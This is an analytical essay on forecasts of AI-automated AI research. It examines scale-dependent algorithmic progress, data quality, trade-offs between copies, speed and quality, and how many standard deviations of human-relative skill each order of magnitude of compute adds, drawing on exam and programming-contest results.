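These figures depend on extending lines fitted to tiny models across roughly five more orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have spent years learning to tune Transformers and far less time scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The evidence that the gap grows is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

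It is tempting to conclude that a hundredfold saving must be worth less than a hundredfold increase in compute at the frontier. With slopes like these, it is worth more. Suppose the multiplier is 100 at compute C and changes with compute as C^s. The new method with compute C then matches the old method with x times as much, where

x = 100 × x^s,  so  x = 100^(1/(1−s))

For the Transformer and the LSTM, s is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, which means that the multiplier almost doubles with each OOM.

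| As the old method's compute grows tenfold, the multiplier | Saving at the old level | Equivalent increase at full compute |
|---|---|---|
| almost doubles (LSTM to Transformer) | 100× | 600× |
| stays the same | 100× | 100× |
| halves | 100× | 35× |

A company with plenty of compute can gain more from a new design than the compute saving suggests. Because savings depend on scale, forecasters can go wrong when they turn past savings into a yearly rate and apply it to a period when compute is no longer growing.

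### Research on hardware that stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mixture of experts, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. In their example, a company trains the same design with more compute every year. Compared with an LSTM, the design's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, it stays twice as efficient, so the growth is zero. The 63% comes entirely from larger training runs and would stop if training compute stopped growing.

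Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this reasoning to the years from 2017 to 2025, using an earlier version of the MIT results. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency improved 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have improved only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the Transformer.

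Even this estimate may overstate the contribution of ideas that work at any scale. It treats the mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study with a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another with a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The gain from reinforcement learning probably also depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from rewards. Nobody has measured how this gain changes with compute.

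In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden adjust r, the number of times software doubles when researchers double their cumulative effort, to account for the easy discoveries that would run out on fixed hardware. As AI systems improve their own software, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Before the correction, they estimate r at about 3. They then compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a statistical model to about a hundred systems and found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet experiment gave a doubling time of 16 months. A fixed target like AlexNet never requires larger hardware, so Davidson and Houlden treat the slower rate as progress without new hardware scales:

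3 × 9/16 ≈ 1.7

They lower this to 1.2 because discoveries should get harder to find before AI takes over the research. Without the hardware correction, their other steps give an r of about 2.1. The comparison of two image-recognition studies therefore determines whether the central estimate is well above the threshold or only just above it.

This comparison is limited evidence for that conclusion. Davidson and Houlden note in a footnote that Hernandez and Brown's measurement does not keep hardware fixed either. As the compute needed to match AlexNet fell, researchers worked at ever smaller scales. On fixed hardware, they would keep using all the compute and performance would rise, and Davidson and Houlden think progress might then be slightly faster. The studies also used different methods, which could explain some of the gap between 9 and 16 months. And if larger scales had made discoveries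 easier to find, efficiency should have improved faster for higher accuracy targets, which take more compute, but Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate.

The ratio of 9 to 16 is close to the 7 to 13 in the Forethought calculation for language models. The agreement is probably luck, because much of the second figure depends on one invention.

Gains on fixed hardware could also be larger than either correction suggests. Human researchers would have had little time to look for methods that work best at the scale of the first fully automated researchers (10²⁸ FLOP in Davidson and Houlden's forecast), so AI systems might find many of them quickly. Forethought concludes that scale dependence can move a forecast up or down, because past discoveries at smaller scales are weaker evidence of what remains to be found at larger ones.

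### Better data and stronger teachers

Forecasters usually call everything that isn't compute "algorithmic progress". Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large part of it comes from better training data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions much like the ones in the tests. He thinks that matching Qwen3 with Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of that data were unlimited.

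Millidge also points to how much AI companies pay for human expertise. The training-data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI companies. Doctors and people with PhDs write training questions, answers and explanations. These can bring a model close to the experts' level, but the experts can't write examples of research that is beyond them. Because models need so much expert help, Millidge expects advanced AI to arrive later. He says his argument rests on experience rather than detailed evidence, and he proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

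In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Replacing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is far less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the separate results would give.

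Patel and Han don't dismiss work on model design, since much of it stopped large training runs from failing, which hardly matters in a small experiment. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text without harm. Forethought mentions a study in which the benefit of filtering data shrank as compute grew, until no filtering worked best. If the multiplier halved with each OOM, a hundredfold saving would be worth only 35-fold at full compute, as in the last row of the table above.

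The best counter-evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of web text, using the same eight chips. Contestants can't improve the data, yet the record time fell about 25-fold in under two years, so training speed doubled roughly every five months. Code that runs faster on those chips also lowers the time, and the contest began from a baseline that nobody had tuned very hard. Still, the record shows that researchers can find large gains without better data or bigger machines, at least for small models and a modest target.

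The MIT results don't settle how much data contributed. Fogelson, a co-author, has said that they do not claim data explains the gains their experiments left out. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, but a model trained on mathematics may solve many more problems without predicting web pages any better. A study could therefore find little progress from data on one measure and a great deal on another.

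Distillation is harder to extend to the frontier than better filtering is, because giving the student model 100 times more compute doesn't give it a better teacher. A company that already has the best model has to create better training data itself.

It might do so by having its model attempt a problem many times, keeping the solutions that pass a check, and training the next model on those. Davidson and Houlden expect AI systems to produce demonstrations of clearly superhuman work in this period. They guess that better data could make AI learning 3 to 300 times as efficient as human learning. They also warn that producing such data may take a lot of compute that earlier training did not need.

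In reply to Patel and Han's results, Greenblatt also argued that choosing data often means trying several collections and seeing which one produces the best model, and that automated researchers could do this very quickly. So even if most past progress came from data, AI systems might speed it up. This is a good answer to the claim that data work can't be automated, but it doesn't help where the knowledge a model needs is missing from all the available data.

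### Where human examples run out

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow once models reach human level. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that models which learn from human data can approach the human range more easily than they can exceed it. He compares them to a poor country that grows quickly by copying richer countries' technology and slows down when it has to invent its own.

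Reinforcement learning enabled AlphaGo to surpass the play in its human examples, with no visible slowdown in its progress. Ord doubts that reinforcement learning can take language models beyond their human examples as broadly as pretraining improved them, because it gives a model so little information to learn from.

His calculation compares the information a model receives with the computation it does. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer is graded right or wrong. That grade provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the model receives roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as in pretraining.

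These are upper limits, and Ord notes that the exact wording of a forum comment may contain many useless bits, while a single bit about whether a proof works can be very valuable. He thinks the shortage will reduce the breadth of what models learn more than their depth in the subjects companies choose to train. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that nobody had aimed for, and he expects fewer such surprises from reinforcement learning.

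In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that models need 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. If progress beyond expert level depends on training that scales this poorly, each order of magnitude will improve models less beyond that level than it did during the years of pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on this scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. The first point is fair, but the second again describes catch-up progress, which doesn't show how expensive new capabilities will be.

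Benchmark scores have risen faster since reasoning models appeared, with no sign yet of a general slowdown, which counts somewhat against Ord's expectation. But many of those tests have answers that a computer can check, whereas a choice of research direction may take months to succeed or fail.

### What older methods could never do

Fixed-performance measurements can also understate progress. No amount of compute would have let GPT-3 process images, and Gundlach and colleagues note in an appendix that the multiplier may be undefined in such cases.

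Long documents are a less extreme example. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the original Transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful arithmetic. Multi-query attention, invented in 2019, greatly reduced the memory needed but made the model slightly worse on texts of the same length. Later versions recovered most of that loss.

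This invention helped models read texts they could not read before, but it would appear to have made AI less efficient if measured at a fixed level of performance on short texts. Patel and Han give a similar warning about their own results, in which a later version of the same technique does not count as a gain.

Doing the same with less compute also has a natural limit. Davidson and Houlden note that nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for a single step of its output. That limit doesn't apply to getting more capability from a fixed amount of training compute, which is how they interpret their forecast of 6 to 16 OOMs.

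The evidence behind the forecast mostly measures compute savings at a fixed level of performance. The largest such gain that Davidson and Houlden cite for language models is 2 OOMs in three years, at GPT-2's level. To get from there to 6 OOMs at the frontier, we have to assume that the gains reach three times as many OOMs and that they improve capability as much as they save compute.

Whether this assumption is too generous or too cautious depends on where the gains come from. It is probably too cautious for an invention like the Transformer, because the advantage grows with scale. It is far too generous for distillation and may be somewhat generous for better filtering. Nobody knows how future software progress would divide between these sources, so an OOM of software is a much less certain quantity than an OOM of chips.

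### Testing the inference

Nobody can afford to run old methods with 100 times the compute of today's best models, but researchers could run the same test further back, using the methods of 2020 and GPT-3's compute:

1. Train a model with 2020 methods and 3 × 10²³ FLOP.
2. Find how much compute current methods need to match it. Suppose the answer is 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredfold saving.
3. Train a model with current methods and the full 3 × 10²³ FLOP.
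4. Train a model with 2020 methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and compare it with the model from step 3.

If the last two models performed about equally well, the inference would hold over that range. The saving would have understated frontier progress if the model from step 3 did better, and overstated it if that model did worse. The most expensive run would use about as much compute as GPT-4. Repeating the test with old and new data, and without any text written by stronger models, would separate the sources of the gain. The researchers would need to compare abilities as well as loss.

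In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and measuring each group's software progress. This would test the effect of fixed hardware much better than comparing old image-recognition studies. They acknowledge that testing whether methods work at frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

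None of these models would be better than the best human researchers, so the tests could still miss a slowdown that starts there. Researchers could imitate the limit of human knowledge by removing all mathematics above high-school level from the training text, then checking whether each OOM improves a model as much above that level as below it. They would have to remove the advanced material very thoroughly, because even a little of it could teach the model what it was supposed to discover.

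## More copies, faster copies or smarter ones?

A company with a fixed number of chips can use an efficiency gain to make an AI researcher more capable, run more copies of it, or make each copy think faster. Using six OOMs only for copies would produce a vast workforce of researchers no better than the best humans, while using them only for quality would produce about as many researchers as before, with abilities no human has. To predict what the company will end up with, we therefore need to know how it will divide the gain as well as how many OOMs it will have.

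### What a better model costs to run

A language model does about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so

copies × tokens per second per copy = FLOP per second / (2 × parameters)

Chips that can run 1,000 copies of a model can run roughly 500 at twice the speed. If the model had twice as many parameters, the same chips could run only 500 copies at the original speed.

Better models usually have more parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), known as the Chinchilla study, recommends increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so each should grow as the square root of compute, and a model trained with ten times the compute should have √10, or about 3.2, times the parameters. That model needs about three times as much compute per token to run, so the same chips can run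 only about a third as many copies. Under the older advice, summarised in *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), ten times the training compute went with 5.5 times the parameters, so the compute needed per token rose even faster.

That is the cost of improving a model with more chips. Better software is cheaper to use, because new methods can produce the better model without extra parameters. Suppose a company's training becomes ten times as efficient:

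| How the company uses the gain | Parameters | Copies on the same chips | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model of the old quality with a tenth of the compute | about a third | about 3× | unchanged |
| Trains a new model with all the old compute | unchanged | unchanged | up by one OOM |

The estimate of a threefold gain in copies may be too low. Davidson and Houlden estimate in their Forethought paper that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model of given quality by a factor of two to four. For a tenfold gain, the equivalent range is 3.2 to 10. The upper figures apply if the new methods reduce the number of parameters but not the amount of training text.

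Some improvements make a model more capable and also reduce the compute needed to run it. DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but gave it 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and used about a quarter as much compute per token.

Developers have since gone further, deliberately training small models on far more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that parameter counts have roughly halved every 15 months relative to the Chinchilla optimum. This trend can't continue indefinitely. The same paper cites one study in which models below a critical size could not learn rare and complex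 tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks used up their capacity. Original research probably involves many rare and complex tasks.

### Greenblatt's split

In his 2025 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that each OOM of effective compute would give 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals. Over 6 OOMs, the first two add up as follows:

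| | At full automation | After 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50× | 200× |
| Total labour, in human researchers | 1 million | 4 billion |

The 3 seems to be √10 rounded, since six factors of √10 multiply to 1,000, while six factors of 3 multiply to 729. Six factors of 1.25 multiply to about 3.8, which he rounds to 4.

Most of the initial 50-fold speed comes from sources other than faster thinking. Greenblatt counts a factor of 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for direct speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for switching between models and varying how much compute each task gets. These multiply to 60, which he rounds down to 50. At 200 times human speed, purely mental work that takes a person four years would take about a week, but an experiment that occupies the company's chips for a month would still take a month.

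Davidson and Houlden apply the same split to their own starting point. They start with 30,000 AI researchers working at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 900,000 humans, and end with 30 million at 120 times human speed, equivalent to 3.6 billion.

Greenblatt doesn't claim this division is the best one. He includes copies partly because some work benefits more from extra workers than from greater intelligence, and partly because he expects the company to run many cheap, weaker models alongside its best ones. The company would also have to shorten its training runs to fit several generations into a year, which favours smaller and faster models.

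The split gives the company nearly the full benefit of both rows in the table of uses above. This is plausible because Greenblatt means gains from better algorithms, as he later clarified, not from more chips. Researchers often find improvements that let a model run faster or on less compute without making it more capable. Davidson and Houlden list several, including storing a model's numbers with less precision, removing unneeded parameters and sending easy tasks to a smaller model. A company that cared only about quality would have to ignore these improvements. Greenblatt thinks it would get perhaps 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations per OOM instead of 1.2, so giving up all the extra copies and speed would raise quality very little.

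This answer is plausible, but it means his OOMs include savings in running costs, which the usual definition of effective compute leaves out. Someone who assumes 6 OOMs of pure training efficiency and then adds a thousandfold increase in copies may be counting gains that the forecast doesn't include.

Recent growth in the supply of AI labour allows a rough check on Greenblatt's split. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything except extra compute. Greenblatt's split would give 1.9 in a year with half an OOM of software progress and 3.75 in a year with a whole OOM. Because the agents also changed during the year, the comparison shows little more than that his guess is not wildly wrong.

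Greenblatt also mostly ignores innovations that improve quality by using much more compute per task. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if performance depends on extra inference compute (the compute a model uses when it runs), a company can run fewer copies at once. In an example from Ord, reasoning training led a model to write chains of thought about 30 times as long. If the AI researchers needed another 30-fold increase to reach their higher quality, the gain in copies would fall from 1,000-fold to about 33-fold.

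### Counting everything as copies

Davidson and Houlden's model counts every improvement as extra copies, so it doesn't have to split gains between more, faster and smarter copies. It treats each doubling of training efficiency as 2 doublings of copies, which is between the 1.7 estimated from experiments and the 2.5 estimated from human productivity.

Both of these figures include half a doubling for running costs, because better software spares the company the extra parameters that a better model would otherwise need. The remaining 1.2 or 2 doublings are the estimated increase in useful output for each FLOP spent running the model. Small differences in this estimate become very large over several OOMs:

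| Doublings of copies per doubling of training efficiency | One OOM is worth | Six OOMs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 50× the copies | 16 billion × |
| 2 | 100× the copies | 1 trillion × |
| 2.5 | 320× the copies | 1,000 trillion × |

On the middle estimate, Greenblatt's million human equivalents would become a million trillion. That is 250 million times his own total of 4 billion, which counts only copies and speed. Nearly all of the difference comes from the value assigned to quality in the model.

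In the median version of the model, making copies faster speeds up research more than adding copies does. Multiplying the number of copies by x multiplies the pace of research by x^0.3, while making every copy x times as fast multiplies it by x^0.5. Thirty times as many copies therefore speed up research 2.8 times, and copies that are thirty times as fast speed it up 5.5 times. Both exponents are below 1 because experiments need compute, which stays fixed. The exponent for adding copies is lower because researchers working at the same time also get in each other's way.

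By these formulas, Greenblatt's thousandfold increase in copies would make research about 8 times faster, and his fourfold increase in speed would double the pace again. Total labour would grow 4,000-fold, but research would go only about 16 times faster, before allowing for discoveries getting harder to find.

The exponent for copies could well be too low. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would work 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If so, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would do six times as much work, provided they never duplicated each other's efforts. The formula gives only twice as much.

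For quality, the conversion implies that each OOM makes research 4 times as fast, because 100^0.3 is about 4. In an online discussion of the paper, Davidson compared this with a second estimate. He based it on AI 2027's survey on how much a company would gain by replacing median researchers with top experts, and on Greenblatt's figures for the effective compute between them. The second estimate was only 2.2 times per OOM, and Davidson acknowledged that his model might give too much weight to quality.

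The two estimates are closer than they look because the 2.2 covers only the quality part of Greenblatt's split. By the formulas above, the extra copies and speed contribute another factor of about 1.6 per OOM, for a total of about 3.5.

| Greenblatt's 6 OOMs | Increase | Effect on research pace |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000× | 8× |
| Speed | 4× | 2× |
| Quality | 6 steps of 2.2× each | about 110× |

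So even on the lower estimate, quality is worth more than copies and speed together. But that estimate comes from comparing median researchers with top ones, and applying it six times assumes that each step beyond the best human helps as much as a step below that level.

### Can many researchers replace a better one?

One reader of the Forethought paper objected that within months of full automation, AI systems might make advances that no number of human-level researchers could make in the same time. A researcher who had understood the whole internet might easily come up with ideas that would be almost impossible for anyone else. In that case, data on the effect of adding ordinary researchers to a field would be of little use for predicting the effect of adding better ones.

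Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from better researchers rather than more of them. He explained that the model uses an estimate of how many extra researchers would match a small improvement in ability, then assumes that each further improvement speeds up research by the same factor, so it never compares a genius directly with a crowd. He called it extremely unrealistic to assume that literal copies would keep helping no matter how many there were. But most of the model's copies stand for better researchers, so the assumption might be roughly right for them.

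That makes the arithmetic defensible, though the word "copies" no longer means much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) criticises Davidson and Houlden for relying mainly on how much more efficiently AI systems reach the same performance, and argues that research taste is a more useful measure. In the newer forecasting model it introduced, Lifland and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Model, extra coding labour matters less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. If research works this way, the number of parallel workers is an unnatural measure of its most important input, taste.

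Suppose only one in a hundred proposed experiments is worth running, and the company's chips can run ten experiments a day. A thousand times as many researchers with the same judgment would propose a thousand times as many experiments, but the company could still run only ten a day. Researchers who picked good experiments one time in ten would make progress ten times as fast. Extra researchers would help if they examined each proposal more carefully, but only as far as they could tell good proposals from bad.

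Copies also have the same training and, at least initially, the same ideas. In a forum discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one participant argued that human researchers bring different backgrounds, whereas AI researchers would be clones. Another replied that the copies would work on different tasks, so they wouldn't all be repeating the same attempt at one problem. The reply is convincing for work that a company can divide up, such as writing code or running tests, but weaker for a problem that every copy would approach in the same wrong way.

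### Trading training for thinking time

Companies already make a similar exchange when they let a weaker model think longer or try a problem many times. Training and inference can replace each other because they do related work. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of AI players of Hex, found a simple trade-off between the two kinds of compute. It explains that thinking longer can be so effective because a search during a game has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to prepare the program for every position it might meet.

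Ord draws on that study and on work by Epoch AI for his rates of exchange between pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning. He estimates that these increases improve a model by about the same amount:

| Kind of compute | Increase with the same effect | OOMs per OOM of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100× | 1 |
| Inference | 1,000× | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000× | 3 |

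The reinforcement learning figure is the least certain. Ord got it by comparing slopes on an OpenAI chart for its first reasoning model. A hundred times the inference compute raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times the reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI considers these data thin and notes that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes. It also cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, so the rate may depend heavily on the method.

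The rate for inference has more support. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated that developers could save about 1 OOM of training compute by spending 1 to 2 OOMs more on inference. Ruiloba Portilla found a similar tradeoff in newer data. To reach 70% on a set of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. He calls this 1.4 OOMs, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 OOMs. Smaller models also use less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute was probably smaller still.

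These rates affect how a company should divide its chips between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that if β OOMs of training compute can replace α OOMs of inference compute, using a fraction α / (α + β) of the total for training minimizes the compute needed to reach a given performance. If one OOM of training replaces 1.5 OOMs of inference, as in Ord's estimate, training should get 60% of the compute and inference 40%.

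Each of these exchange rates holds only over a limited range. At Ord's rate, matching 6 OOMs of pretraining would take 9 OOMs of inference, a billion times as much computation for every task. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade often works only over a few OOMs. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every period he examined.

The limit depends on the task. If a computer can check answers easily and failures do little harm, a weak model can keep trying until it succeeds. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that as many as 6 further OOMs of inference could be useful for such tasks, including formal proofs and programs with automatic tests. On difficult problems, a better model usually gains more from thinking longer. When Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the one with nine times the training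 compute gained about five times as much per extra token on a hard scientific coding benchmark. On an easier tool-use test, the smaller model gained more.

Lifland's reply to Ord is about harder tasks. At Ord's rates, the 4 OOMs that Lifland counts between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would equal 6 OOMs of inference if they all came from pretraining and 2 OOMs if they all came from reinforcement learning. But METR's results show GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, levelling off at a time horizon of about 10 minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 reached more than two hours. GPT-5 looked slightly more expensive than GPT-4o on 10-minute tasks, but Lifland calls the saving on two-hour tasks essentially infinite, because no practical amount of inference would have let the older model do them.

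He admits that this is oversimplified, since a model has some chance of success at every task length. Epoch AI agrees on the main point, though, and says reinforcement learning let models do many of METR's tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference. A rate such as 100 copies per OOM can therefore be reasonable for work that the existing AI researchers can already do, but far too low for problems that none of them can solve.

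## How many standard deviations does a tenfold gain add?

In Greenblatt's split, each OOM of effective compute raises quality by about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) among human professionals. He describes the figure as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". By the earlier arithmetic, higher quality accelerates research more than extra copies and speed combined, so most of the gain from six OOMs would depend on this figure.

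### Ranks and standard deviations

A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average. If an ability follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one SD of the average. We can then convert between SDs and ranks:

rank = number of people × (1 − Φ(z))

Here z is the number of SDs above the median, and Φ(z) is the share of people below that level. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research works through a profession of 2 million people:

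| SDs above the median | Share of people who are better | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | half | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 16% | about 300,000 |
| 2 | 2% | about 50,000 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1 in 30,000 | 63 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | just above the best |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | 1 in 800 billion | best of 400,000 Earths |

The profession has no one past 5 SDs, so he imagines many Earths, each with its own 2 million professionals, and picks the best person from all of them.

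Each additional SD means overtaking a larger share of the people still ahead. Going from 0 to 1 SD means overtaking about two thirds of them, and going from 4 to 5 means overtaking more than 99%.

### Two models that part at the top

Greenblatt offers two models of what an OOM adds. In the rank model, each OOM improves an AI's rank 20-fold, which would take it from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. He thinks this holds from about the top quarter of the profession upward. In the SD model, each OOM adds 1.2 SDs.

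The models give the same result for an AI in about the top 6% of the profession, where moving up 1.2 SDs improves its rank 20-fold. But they give very different results for an AI as good as the tenth-best person. There, moving up another 1.2 SDs improves its rank roughly 500-fold, and a 20-fold improvement in rank requires only 0.6 SDs.

| An AI as good as the 10th-best researcher | Rank model | SD model |
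|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 4.4 SDs above the median | 4.4 SDs above the median |
| Gain from 6 OOMs | 64-million-fold in rank | 7.2 SDs |
| Final level | best of 6 million Earths, or 7.4 SDs | 11.6 SDs |
| Lead over the best human | 2.5 SDs | 6.7 SDs |

The gap comes from the tails of the two models, which describe how quickly better people become rare. If an AI starts at the median and gains x OOMs, the share of people who are still better than it is roughly

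rank model: 10^(−1.3x)

SD model: 10^(−0.3x²)

The exponent grows linearly with x in the rank model and with the square of x in the SD model. We can't use data from ordinary people to determine which model is right several orders of magnitude past the best human, because no one performs at that level.

Greenblatt prefers the SD model well above the level of top humans because he thinks the rank model predicts too little progress there. In Go, for example, perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human player able to beat the best program we could build. Around the level of top humans, he expects the rank model to fit better, because the SD model predicts faster progress through that range than he thinks AI has usually made. If the first two orders of magnitude followed the rank model and the other four followed the SD model, the total gain would be about 6 SDs instead of 7.2.

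### Exams

The figure of roughly 1 SD per OOM comes mainly from comparing AI models on tests that people also take. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a few dozen exams. Greenblatt converts each percentile into SDs and subtracts. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile (0.25 SDs below the median) and GPT-4 at the 83rd (0.95 SDs above it), a difference of 1.2 SDs. He uses the version of GPT-4 that can't see images, because GPT-3.5 couldn't either.

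| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile (no vision) | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| SAT, reading and mathematics | 87th and 70th | 93rd and 89th | 0.5 on average |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 0–7th | 43rd–59th | 1.9 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 10th–19th | 0 |

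Greenblatt gives the figures down to AP Calculus, which average 1.2 SDs. The last three exams, also in OpenAI's list, widen the range to between no gain and 2.6 SDs. GPT-4 also made no progress on two AP English exams.

To get a rate, we divide the gain by the number of OOMs between the models. Greenblatt estimates 1 to 1.5 OOMs, because outside estimates put GPT-3.5's training compute at about a tenth of GPT-4's and OpenAI charged about 20 times less per token for GPT-3.5. His exams therefore imply 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, so both the gain and the number of OOMs are estimates.

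Percentiles also depend on who else sat the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a paper on training a small model for the American bar exam, summarises Martinez's critique of GPT-4's 90th-percentile result on that exam. The percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were retaking it, so the group was weaker than test-takers in general and the percentile overstated how well GPT-4 did.

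Comparing models with a strong group whose scores are close together can inflate the gain instead. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models with 1,255 trainee plastic surgeons on their annual exam. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly, which put it at the 3rd percentile, and GPT-4 answered 78%, which put it at the 97th. That is a gain of 3.8 SDs, or at least 2.5 per OOM. The trainees had all studied the same subject, so their scores varied little and an SD was only about 7 points. The same 27-point gain would be fewer SDs in a more varied group.

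Greenblatt wants to know how far an OOM moves an AI within a profession, but he measures SDs among everyone who takes the SAT or the GRE. Professionals probably differ less from each other in the relevant skills than the general public does, so his method probably understates the gain. He acknowledges this problem but thinks other sources of error are larger.

### Programming contests

Greenblatt also compares three OpenAI reasoning models on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. He finds that o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about 1 SD better than o1. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has the underlying numbers, from simulated contests that took place after the models' training data ended.

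| Model | Rating | Percentile | SDs from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | −1.2 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | 0.3 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | 1.2 |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | 99.8th | 2.9 |

The steps between the reasoning models are 0.9 and 1.65 SDs. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI said o3 took ten times the compute of o1, and he guesses that o1 took about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1-preview. On the AIME mathematics contest, he again finds about 1 SD per step.

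He thinks these steps fit the SD model better than the rank model. But only the step from o1 to o3 is a fair test, since o1-preview was outside the top quarter, where he expects the rank model to work. The share of competitors who were better than the AI fell from 11% for o1 to 0.2% for o3, a 55-fold improvement in rank. That improvement would take 1.34 OOMs under the rank model and 1.38 under the SD model, so the step hardly favours either.

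Greenblatt's comparison also covers only reinforcement learning compute, and a reader of his post objected that this was probably a small part of the total. If reinforcement learning was a tenth of o1's training compute, a tenfold increase in it would less than double the total, and the gain per OOM of total compute would be several times larger. Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement in contests like these anyway. That seems right for programming contests, but less so for fields where answers are hard to check.

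Some of the difference between models may come from how they use compute during the contest. OpenAI also tested o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training in programming. It reached the 93rd percentile by itself, the 96th when the researchers discarded programs that failed the public tests, and the 98th with a more elaborate way of choosing among many attempts. The rise from the 93rd to the 98th is a gain of 0.6 SDs, half of what Greenblatt expects from an OOM, and it required no further training.

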